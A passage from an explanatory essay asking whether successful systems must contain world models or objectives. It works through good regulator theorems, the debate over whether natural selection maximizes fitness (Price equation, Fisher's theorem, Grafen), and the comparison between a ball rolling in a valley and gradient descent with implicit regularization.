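| 2 | 5/32 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 9/32 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 17/32 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

With four bits visible, the player guesses correctly for the 16 strings that end in 1, and these all produce 00000. The string 00000 also produces 00000, so 17 of the 32 strings give that output. The other 15 strings come out unchanged, and each occurs with probability 1/32. The output entropy is therefore (17/32) log₂(32/17) + (15/32) × 5, or about 2.83 bits.

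B is 1 in this game because of a special starting distribution. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a player who always guessed 11111 would always get 00000, and so would remove one bit without seeing anything.

The fifth bit removes another 2.83 bits of entropy. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the total removed. After seeing four bits, the player has narrowed the string down to two candidates but still guesses wrong half the time, and nearly every wrong guess leaves a different string. At that point the player has removed far less entropy than the theorem allows, and the fifth bit makes up much of the difference.

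An observer can also use the theorem in reverse. Someone who saw the entropy fall from 5 bits to 2.83 could conclude that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. This is correct but weak, since the player actually had 4 bits. Starting only from strings that end in 1 would give a better estimate, because the same strategy would then remove all 4 bits of entropy, which implies that the player had at least 3 bits of information.

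Having information doesn't guarantee success. A player who saw all five bits and entered the opposite of each would have 5 bits of mutual information with the string but remove no entropy. Mutual information also requires much less than a world model. A shadow's position carries information about the sun's position, but the shadow doesn't use that information.

The theorem can also fail to detect information that a goal clearly requires. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone has to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it isn't. A blind policy of staying at home fails every day, which makes the outcome predictable and removes the full bit of entropy. Someone who succeeds on 99 percent of days removes only 0.92 bits, so the theorem doesn't show that they know anything about the weather. Yet an observer could infer the weather from their choice with at least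 99 percent accuracy, so the choice must carry at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather. The observer can draw this conclusion only by specifying which outcome counts as success.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues have an observer divide the world into an agent and its environment, then choose which of their combined states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the good states include a group that the combined system never leaves once it has entered. The theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete time steps, and the agent doesn't have to see its whole environment.

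Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, in a room that warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heating on, its temperature each minute is 19, 20, 21, 20, 19, and so on. An observer who counts 18 to 22 degrees as good can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

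These beliefs change consistently. If the room is at 19 or 20 and the heating runs for a minute, the room must then be at 20 or 21. If the sensor detects 21, the thermostat switches off, and its belief "20 or 21" is true. Otherwise the room is at 20, and the thermostat stays on with the belief "19 or 20". The evidence supports a more precise belief, but Virgo and colleagues permit an agent to forget.

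They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way, with consistent beliefs that always imply its goal is being met. The proof is short because the beliefs restate which combinations of states are safe. For each state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can safely accompany it and calls that list a belief. Attributing beliefs to the agent therefore adds no new fact about its mechanism.

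The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and doubt that it is worth taking seriously. A detective who rules out suspects as evidence comes in is at the other extreme, and the beliefs attributed to the detective would reflect real knowledge of the case. The two cases differ in how much the beliefs depend on the agent's changing state, but Virgo and colleagues don't yet offer a way to measure this.

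### Agents that can follow many instructions

Richens and colleagues get a stronger conclusion by assuming much broader success. Their agent receives instructions such as to reach one state and then another, or to complete either of two sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They also assume that the environment has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. The agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random.

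An investigator can then work out those probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70 percent of pushes and closes again by itself. Before a series of ten pushes, the robot must raise its left arm, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, or its right arm, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The chance of at most six openings is 35 percent, and the chance of at most seven is 62 percent. An ideal robot therefore raises its right arm for every k up to 6 and its left arm from 7 onward. From this switch at seven out of ten, the investigator can estimate the probability at about 0.7.

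Ten pushes give only a rough estimate, since any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would lead to the same choices. In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ the investigator's estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of one half and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information. Agents that only pursue goals for the next step need not contain a model in this sense. Their choices may show which action is more likely to work, but not how likely it is.

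Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent "contains" a model in the sense that its policy encodes one, but they don't prove that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every combination of instruction and history would satisfy the theorem, just as a table of moves can match a search in the counter game.

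*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can act at random and can't fully see the state, provided that δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or choice, and its choices would reveal nothing. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Because there is no time limit, the agent can make its first choice and then wander at random until it happens to complete the required attempts. It uses its knowledge only in that first choice, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, the agent could succeed without knowing the underlying world.

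### Only what the tasks test

Few real agents are good at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that such competence is generally unattainable, and that an agent has to model only the transitions that matter for what it does well. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only good average performance on a chosen set of prediction tasks, rather than success at every goal.

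Nayebi's argument uses bets between two outcomes. Suppose one history makes rain 80 percent likely and another makes it 20 percent likely, and an agent meets the two equally often. If its memory didn't distinguish them, it would bet the same way after both and win 50 percent of its bets on average, which is 37.5 percent below the best possible rate of 80 percent. Any agent that does better than this must store some difference between the histories. But if no bet depended on the difference, the agent could forget it without winning fewer bets.

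Information about the environment can also be in different places. Richens and colleagues studied agents that receive their task as an input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that have to work out their situation from experience, so what they learn about it must be in their memory. If an agent has no memory, the information may be in its policy. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) starts from the fact that any policy is optimal in only some environments, so learning that a policy is optimal reveals something about the environment.

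### What the ball, the cap and the thermostat need

If a ball starts at one of eight equally likely spots in a valley, rolling to the bottom removes 3 bits of uncertainty about its position. A controller that did nothing would get the same result, so B is at least 3, and the ball reaching the bottom is no evidence that it used information about where it started. Similarly, a bottle cap doesn't respond to the movement of the water. Its width carries information about the neck of the bottle, but the designer supplied that information and the cap doesn't use it.

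The thermostat needs only a little information. Over one cycle in the earlier example, the temperature is 20 degrees half the time, 19 a quarter of the time, and 21 a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing whether the heating is on reduces this to 1 bit, so the thermostat's state carries half a bit of information about the room's temperature. A system that succeeded at thousands of different long tasks would need far more, which supports Dennett's view that broad success constrains what is inside the system.

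None of these theorems shows that a successful system stores an objective. Touchette and Lloyd measure only entropy, Virgo and colleagues let the observer choose the goal, and Richens and colleagues give the goal to the agent as an instruction. The method of Richens and colleagues needs both the goal and the policy to recover the model, while methods for inferring a goal usually need the policy and a model. The theorems also don't require the system to search, since stored responses could produce the same behavior. The Sokoban network's success at the puzzles would not have been enough to show that it plans, and the evidence for planning came from examining its internal values.

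## Does natural selection maximize anything?

The process that produces a successful system may not store an objective either. The standard example is natural selection, which produced eyes and wings without a mind or a plan. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky describes selection as a naturally occurring optimizer with an implicit preference for better replicators. Biologists disagree about whether selection maximizes fitness, roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves. According to Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, many ecologists take it for granted that it does, but most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify this assumption.

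### Organs without foresight

The case for calling selection an optimizer is that it produces organs that chance would almost never produce. Suppose a useful trait requires one particular DNA base, out of four, at each of 20 sites. A random sequence has about one chance in a trillion of getting them all right, so the trait represents 40 bits of optimization. But if each correct base helps an organism leave more offspring, selection can keep the correct ones as they arise. Finding the correct base at one site by random draws takes four attempts on average, so finding all 20 takes about 80 attempts instead of a trillion.

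This process involves no foresight of the finished trait, which is its main limitation. If the bases help only when all 20 are present, selection has nothing to retain along the way and does no better than chance. Still, skeptics about maximization need to explain why selection so regularly leads to well-adapted organisms. Birch says this becomes less clear if we give up the idea that selection climbs toward higher fitness.

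### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is any measurable trait, such as height, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. An individual's fitness is w, and the population's mean fitness is w̄. The covariance, Cov(w, z), represents selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E(w Δz) is the average, over all parents, of this difference multiplied by the parent's fitness. This term covers everything except selection, including mutation and changes in the surroundings.

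Now let the trait be fitness itself, and suppose that offspring always have the same fitness as their parents. The last term is then zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives this as a simple form of Ronald Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection". Variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls under these conditions.

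For example, suppose two asexual types make up equal shares of a population, with fixed fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.1. The mean is 1.05 and the variance is 0.0025, so mean fitness should rise by 0.0025/1.05, or about 0.0024, in one generation. A direct calculation agrees, since the fitter type's share grows to 0.55/1.05, or 52.4 percent, which gives a new mean of 1.0524. Mean fitness keeps rising until almost everyone belongs to the fitter type. Selection therefore maximizes mean fitness in this population, but only up to the fitness of the best type already present.

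New types require mutation, which can reverse the result. If 5 percent of the fitter type's offspring mutate into the other type, the last term of the Price equation contributes −0.0026, and mean fitness falls slightly. Mutation can even let a less fit type replace a fitter one. Suppose one type has a fitness of 1.5 but 40 percent of its offspring have fatal mutations, while another has a fitness of 1.2 and loses only 10 percent. The first type multiplies by 0.9 each generation and the second by 1.08, so the second takes over. Harris calls this "survival of the flattest", because a type on a broad, low fitness peak can outcompete one on a tall, narrow peak, and reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

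The Price equation alone doesn't predict whether fitness will rise or fall. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) quotes critics who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you always have to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is true by definition but argues that rewriting a quantity in another form can reveal what matters about it. That is a good defense of the equation as a tool, but the equation can't show that selection maximizes fitness, because it is true of every population, including those whose fitness falls.

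### When selection lowers mean fitness

Even without mutation, the simple form of Fisher's theorem fails if an individual's fitness depends on what others do. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each belongs to a type that always cooperates or always defects. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator none. If a share p of the population cooperates, cooperators have an average fitness of 3p and defectors 1 + 4p. Defectors always do better, so cooperators become rarer, and mean fitness, which is 1 + 3p − p², falls.

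| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperators' fitness | Defectors' fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.64 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| 13 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Selection alone drives mean fitness from almost 3 to almost 1, which is the lowest value it can have in this population.

Price proposed a reading of Fisher's theorem that holds in such cases. Suppose half the population cooperates, so that cooperators have a fitness of 1.5, defectors have 3, and the mean is 2.25. In the next generation, only a third cooperate. If each type had kept its old fitness, the mean would have risen by 0.25, as the formula predicts. But having fewer cooperators to exploit lowers the mean by 0.61, so overall it falls by 0.36. On Price's reading, the theorem describes only the 0.25 rise.

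Birch rejects the view that selection always pushes fitness up and something else pushes it down, because selection itself made the cooperators rarer and so caused the decline too. Reading the theorem as a description of selection in a constant environment doesn't seem to answer this objection, because the environment here includes the other animals, and selection can't act without changing it. The objection seems decisive, at least if the question is what selection causes.

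Two more recent papers extend the theorem, but neither shows that mean fitness always rises. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, adds terms for other influences on mean fitness, such as new variation from mutation. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, proves a version that holds even when fitness depends on the whole population. This version relates the variance in fitness to how fast the mix of types changes, rather than to the change in mean fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the mix changes quickly while nearly everyone becomes worse off.

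People can miss results like this if they assume that selection favors what they would favor, a mistake Yudkowsky warned against in *Fake Optimization Criteria* (2007). If foxes that limit their breeding leave fewer offspring than the others, the genes for restraint become rarer, even if the whole population later runs out of rabbits and starves. Someone who thinks that evolution aims at harmony might instead expect foxes to limit their breeding to preserve their food supply.

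### A harmful gene that spreads

A gene can also spread while reducing the fitness of every animal that carries it. Normally, an animal with one copy of a gene passes it to half its offspring. Suppose a gene gets into 90 percent of its carriers' sperm and eggs but causes them to leave 20 percent fewer offspring. While the gene is rare, the number of copies multiplies by 2 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.44, each generation. If two copies do no more harm than one, the gene spreads until every animal carries it, and mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.8.

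The Price equation shows that the increase comes from biased inheritance. Let z be the gene's frequency within an individual, which is one half in a carrier with one copy. If 1 percent of the animals are carriers, the covariance between z and fitness is −0.00099, so selection among animals acts against the gene. But biased inheritance adds 0.0032 through the equation's last term, which outweighs this loss. A biologist who treated each animal as maximizing its number of offspring would wrongly expect the gene to disappear.

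### Organisms that act as if maximizing

Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, argues that population geneticists have been testing the wrong claim. When ecologists say that a bird maximizes its fitness, they are comparing the things the bird could do, not states of the population. On this view, a fall in mean fitness needn't count against maximization. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each animal leaves more offspring by defecting, whatever its partner does, although all would do better if all cooperated.

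Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, links the Price equation to the problem of choosing the phenotype, or set of physical and behavioral traits, that gives the highest fitness among those available. The paper measures fitness by the number of sperm or eggs that contribute to offspring, and proves a result in each direction:

- If every individual has the best available phenotype, selection changes no gene's frequency and no alternative phenotype could spread.
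- If no possible gene would change in frequency and no alternative phenotype could spread, every individual has the best available phenotype.

Grafen admits that neither result is very surprising. The approach becomes more informative when it includes chance, because it then determines which average matters. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and the population's average fitness is 4 in good years and 1 in bad ones. A cautious bird leaves 4 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year, while a bold bird leaves 6 and 0. The bold bird leaves more on average, 3 instead of 2.5. But when each count is divided by the population's average fitness that year, the cautious bird gets 1 in both years, while the bold bird gets 1.5 and 0, an average of 0.75. In Grafen's model this relative average is the quantity to maximize, so the cautious bird does better.

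The proofs assume fair inheritance, so they don't cover the harmful gene. The simple model also excludes social behavior, including the prisoner's dilemma, although Grafen has extended the approach in other papers.

Sickle-cell disease shows another limit. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause serious illness. Suppose people with one copy have a fitness of 1, those with none 0.9, and those with two 0.2. Selection then keeps the gene at a frequency of one in nine, and with random mating only about 20 percent of people have the fittest combination. Grafen's second result doesn't apply here, because it requires that no possible gene would change in frequency, and an imaginary gene found only in the fittest people would currently have an advantage. A real population can therefore reach a stable equilibrium without meeting the result's condition.

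Birch therefore concludes that Grafen's links don't establish a biologically significant maximization principle. A possible reply is Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory", which treats states like the sickle-cell equilibrium as temporary stops. New mutations may eventually move the population to a state where every individual does the best it can, given what the others do. That depends on the right mutations arising before the environment changes, and theory alone can't determine whether they will. Birch suggests looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those conditions held while a particular trait evolved.

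The two sides are now closer than this suggests. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, adopt a compromise that Birch offered. They accept that technical obstacles remain to a fully general proof that organisms maximize inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives. But they argue that biologists could hardly study social behavior without inclusive fitness. *The inclusive fitness controversy* similarly separates the choice to study well-designed traits from the claim that selection reliably produces them. Studying such traits can be a good way to do research even if that claim is false.

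In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha examines when it is justified to describe organisms as agents. An important condition is unity of purpose, which requires that an organism's traits evolved because they serve the same overall goal. *How many ways can you die?* reports that Okasha accepts that this unity sometimes breaks down, because some traits evolve neutrally or benefit something smaller than the organism, such as a gene. The harmful gene clearly breaks it, since its biased inheritance works against the animal's other traits. Okasha is broadly sympathetic to Grafen's aim of making the idea of design precise (Okasha and Paternotte, *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*). Unity of purpose is a useful condition because it can fail, unlike the claim that an organism maximizes some objective or other.

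### Selection and Bayes' rule

Another argument for treating selection as more than blind change compares it to learning from evidence. If a type has a share xᵢ of the population and a fitness wᵢ, its share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢwᵢ / w̄.

This is the replicator equation, a standard model of selection without mutation. Bayes' rule has the same form:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E).

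A type's share corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and its fitness corresponds to the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 55 percent of the time. After one head, the probability that it is biased rises from 50 percent to 0.55/1.05, or 52.4 percent, exactly as the fitter type's share did in the earlier example.

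In *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, Campbell (2016) concludes from such matches that natural selection is a process of Bayesian inference. This goes too far, because the same arithmetic also applies where nothing is inferred. If someone puts equal sums into two savings accounts, one paying 10 percent interest and one paying nothing, the first will hold 52.4 percent of the money after a year. According to *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012), the Bayesian analogy has so far provided little more than matching labels.

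Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation. The replicator equation is more general because it allows a type's fitness to depend on how common the other types are. In ordinary Bayesian inference, by contrast, a biased coin's probability of landing heads doesn't depend on how strongly anyone believes that it is biased. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, notes that Bayesian updating corresponds to selection without variation, since it only changes the weights of the hypotheses it started with.

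Iacovacci (2026) argues in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that mutation breaks the analogy with Bayesian updating. With mutation, each generation involves a Bayesian update followed by a step in which some offspring change type. This still looks like inference, though not like a single use of Bayes' rule, because it resembles tracking a ship that can move between observations. Iacovacci proposes comparing evolution to an experiment instead, with the mutant offspring as the treated subject and its parent as the control. This is a promising way to measure what mutations do. But the resulting formula for mean fitness is the Price equation under added assumptions, so it gives no new reason to think that evolution has an objective.

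The most recent paper, *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026), restricts the analogy further. It examines when each strategy in a game can be treated as a hypothesis about what the opponent will do. Under this reading, a higher payoff against a move must mean that the hypothesis gave that move a higher probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting has a higher payoff than cooperating against both possible moves, so the "defect" hypothesis would have to give both moves a higher probability than the "cooperate" hypothesis does. This is impossible because each hypothesis's probabilities must add up to one. Scoring strategies based on the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities instead allows a Bayesian reading in every game, but it changes the process so that cooperation spreads in the prisoner's dilemma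 and defection dies out.

The analogy is still useful because proofs about one process can apply to the other. Harper studies populations with a stable mix of several types. Near that mix, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the stable mix and the current one falls as selection proceeds. Selection therefore minimizes this divergence in these cases, but calculating it requires knowing where the population will end up. The divergence is a Lyapunov function, like the energy of the ball in the valley, and is no more evidence of a goal than that energy is.

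### How the four accounts classify selection

If we judge by outcomes, selection is a strong optimizer of eyes, but its score in the prisoner's dilemma depends on how we rank populations. Selection reaches the worst possible outcome and scores zero bits if we rank them by mean fitness, but it reaches the best possible outcome if we rank them by how many animals defect.

Flint's definition avoids this choice because the target doesn't have to be good for anyone. The population with fixed fitnesses returns to the fitter type after someone removes most of that type's members, as long as a few remain. The other population returns to defection after someone adds cooperators. Both are optimizing systems, although mean fitness usually rises in the first and falls in the second.

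If we judge by prediction, the answer depends on which objective we assume. A biologist who has never dissected a particular fish can reasonably predict that the lens of its eye will focus light on its retina, because a fish that sees well is likely to leave more offspring. We can predict the spread of the harmful gene only by considering what increases the number of its copies, and the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma only by ignoring the good of the population.

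Selection only partly fits the fourth account, internal search. Mutation produces variants and selection keeps some of them, which resembles generating candidates and choosing among them. But as Frank points out, nature has no record of each variant's fitness. We work it out from how many descendants the variant leaves. On a strict reading, selection therefore isn't an optimizer, even though Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of one. A dog breeder who measures every puppy and breeds from the tallest comes closer to the definition, because the breeder compares the candidates against a standard. Gradient descent also starts from an objective that someone has written down.

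## How a rolling ball differs from a learning algorithm

Nobody writes down an objective for a ball rolling into a valley, but its motion can be almost the same as that of gradient descent. If x is the ball's horizontal position, V(x) its potential energy there and c the strength of friction, then in a shallow valley

mass × acceleration = −V′(x) − c × velocity,

where V′(x) is the slope of V. In thick syrup, friction is so strong that the left side hardly matters, which leaves

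velocity = −V′(x)/c.

Gradient descent on a loss L(w), the quantity that training lowers, follows the rule

new w = w − s × L′(w),

where s is the step size. Suppose that V = x²/2, L = w²/2 and c = 1, and that both the ball and the program start at 10. If a step of size s counts as s units of time, ten steps of 0.1 take as long as two steps of 0.5.

| Time | Ball in syrup | Program, steps of 0.1 | Program, steps of 0.5 |
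|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.49 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) treats gradient descent as Euler's method, a standard way to approximate a continuous path in short steps. Someone simulating the ball could therefore write the same program. The shorter the steps, the more closely the program follows the ball's path.

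### Swapping the objective

How easily the objective can be replaced is one proposed difference between programs and balls, but it separates only some programs from some balls, and only by degree. The square-root program stores its objective, so a programmer can make it find the square root of three by changing a 2 to a 3 in the slope formula. Moving the ball's resting place means changing the valley, but that can be just as easy. If the valley is a curved track with a screw under one end, turning the screw tilts the track, which adds a term −bx to the potential x²/2 and moves the lowest point from 0 to b. An engineer could also build a chip whose circuits can minimize only one function. Nobody could replace its objective, but it would still run gradient descent.

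More importantly, the valley has to exist before the ball can roll through it, while a program needs only a formula and calculates the slope only at the points it visits. The difference hardly matters when the objective depends on one number, but a neural network can have billions of weights, and nobody could build a physical valley with that many dimensions.

### Evaluating the objective

The code in *The ground of optimization* calculates the objective at every step but never uses the result. It gets the slope from a separate formula, so deleting the line that calculates the objective would leave every estimate unchanged. Evaluating the objective therefore doesn't meaningfully distinguish this program from a rolling ball. Like the ball, gradient descent in this form never checks whether its new estimate is better than the last one.

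Some learning algorithms check after each step whether the loss has fallen, and try a shorter step if it hasn't. Many bacteria do something similar, although nobody programmed them. They compare the sugar concentration around them with the concentration a moment earlier, and change direction less often while it is rising. A bubble in boiling water also moves steadily one way, but it compares nothing. Plain gradient descent makes no such comparison either, so by this standard it belongs with the bubble and the ball rather than with the bacteria.

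### Leaving a policy behind

A learning algorithm also produces something that works after the algorithm has stopped. A trained network's weights determine how it responds to new inputs, whereas rolling into a valley only leaves the ball in a different place.

This difference depends on what people do with the result. In the earlier task of fitting y = wx to the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), half the sum of squared errors is 2.5(w − 2)², so gradient descent settles at w = 2, and the rule y = 2x then predicts 6 for an input of 3. Someone could carve a valley of the same shape and mark the values of w along it. The ball would also stop at 2, and anyone who read the mark and multiplied new inputs by it would make the same predictions. A neural network includes the machinery for applying its weights to new inputs, but a person has to do this for the ball. Gradient descent doesn't always produce a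 policy either, since the square-root program produces only the number 1.414.

### When a failure counts as a fault

On the loss aw²/2, the slope is aw, so each step of gradient descent with step size s multiplies w by 1 − sa. If s is above 2/a, this factor is below −1, and every step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it. With a = 1 and s = 2.5, a starting value of 10 becomes −15, then 22.5, then −33.75. A programmer would call this a fault, but it seems that a ball can't malfunction by getting stuck behind a twig or rolling out over the rim, because it was never supposed to reach the bottom.

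But the computer carried out every instruction correctly, and a lecturer demonstrating divergence would want this result. It is a fault only relative to what someone wanted the program to do. People can give a ball a purpose in the same way. Many aircraft have an instrument with a ball in a curved, liquid-filled tube that shows the pilot whether the plane is slipping sideways. If dirt jams the ball, the instrument is faulty, even though the ball obeys the same physics as before.

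*The ground of optimization* holds that people discover optimizing systems rather than design them. On this view, the world contains countless basins of attraction, and people push things into the ones that lead to the outcomes they want. This is a reasonable account of what a system will do, but we can't use it to determine which outcomes are failures.

### Would different consequences have changed the behavior?

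*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts as an agent any system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had led to different effects. This test doesn't require asking what anyone intended.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chooses 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way 75 percent of the time, choosing left would get the cheese with probability 0.7. A mouse that adapts would switch to left if the experimenter let it discover the change, for example by repeating the trial many times.

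The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by breaking the links between events. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. The mouse therefore cares about the ice only because the ice affects whether it gets the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to thermostats and trained policies. They also consider a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The same reasoning applies to a bottle cap.

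| System | Change | The system alone | The system and whatever produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | The bottle has a wider neck | The cap stays the same size | The designers would have made a wider cap |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | It still turns the heater on in a cold room | The designers would have wired it differently |
| Trained policy | Its actions have different effects | The policy doesn't change once training ends | Training would have produced another policy |

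In each case, the product passes the test only in combination with the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They therefore count a reinforcement-learning training run as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. A fixed policy could still pass if its inputs contained information about the change and it responded appropriately. The test does not establish whether a trained policy pursues the training objective.

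By the same test, the liver, taken together with natural selection, can be described as optimizing survival but not a bank balance. If animals had needed to break down different toxins to survive, natural selection would have favored different livers. But if good health no longer helped people earn money, their livers would be much the same.

The ball is a harder case because it seems to adapt to how its movement affects its height. If the valley sloped the other way, the ball would roll the other way. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can produce false positives. To rule them out, they assume that only decisions respond to their consequences in this way, but whether the ball makes a decision is the question in dispute. A better reply is that the ball responds only to the slope under it. A deep pit dug beyond the next ridge wouldn't change its path. A plain gradient descent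 step has the same limitation, because it depends only on the slope at the current estimate. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a reward that arrives after many actions can change the policy's first action the next time.

Unlike the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, this test works even for a system that makes a single choice between two options. But its result depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. Some training methods use one component, the critic, to predict reward and another, the actor, to choose actions based on the critic's predictions. The test finds two agents with different objectives if the model includes both components, but only one agent, which pursues reward, if the investigator leaves out the critic.

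### What finite steps minimize

Even when a programmer writes down an objective, gradient descent may not minimize exactly that. Barrett and Dherin proved that its steps follow the continuous downhill path of a slightly different function more closely than that of the loss itself. To first order in the step size, this function is

L + (s/4) × |∇L|²,

where |∇L|² is the sum of the squared slopes in all directions. The extra term acts as a penalty on steep places, although nobody put it in the code. Researchers call such an effect implicit regularization. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same function for gradient descent.

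The formula is accurate for the valley w²/2 with steps of 0.1. The slope is w, so the adjusted loss is w²/2 + 0.025w² = 0.525w². In a valley with this adjusted shape, a ball in syrup would go from 10 to 3.50 in one unit of time. That is closer to the program's 3.49 than the 3.68 the ball reached in the original valley. The formula works only for fairly small steps. For steps of 2.5, it predicts that the program will approach the bottom even faster, but the program diverges.

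In this valley the penalty affects only the speed, because the lowest point is still at 0. When many solutions are equally good, the penalty can also change where the program stops. Suppose a model multiplies its input by p and then by q, and should output 1 when given 1. The loss is (1 − pq)²/2, which is zero for every pair of weights with pq = 1. From p = 2 and q = 0, a ball in syrup would stop near p = 2.06 and q = 0.49, because p² − q² stays at 4 along its path. Gradient descent with steps of 0.3 stops near p = 1.97 and q = 0.51. The curvature of the loss is about 4.5 where the ball stops and 4.1 where the program does, so small changes to the weights raise the loss slightly less at the program's solution.

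Barrett and Dherin found the same tendency in a two-weight model of this kind and in networks that classify images. When they deliberately added the penalty to the loss, accuracy on new images improved, which supports their view that the penalty matters. But the tendency depends on the algorithm. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, the extra term involves the sum of the slopes' sizes, not the sum of their squares, and typically makes that sum harder to reduce.

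Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) later found a stronger effect in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They tracked the sharpness of the loss, its greatest curvature in any direction, while training neural networks. On a simple quadratic, gradient descent with step size s diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/s. With a step size of 0.01, one image-classifying network reached this threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to swing back and forth and the loss rose, but training didn't diverge. The sharpness fell back below the threshold and the swings shrank. Similar episodes followed, while the loss fell over the long run.

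This happens because the swings reduce the sharpness. At a distance x from the floor of a narrow valley, the walls add about half the curvature times x² to the loss. Moving along the valley to where the walls are less steep therefore lowers the loss, and gradient descent does this more strongly the wider it swings. Cohen and colleagues averaged out the swings and found that the remaining path runs downhill on the loss but stays where the sharpness is at most 2/s. This description accurately predicted long stretches of training in many networks. Barrett and Dherin's penalty formula helped only slightly before training reached the threshold and failed afterward.

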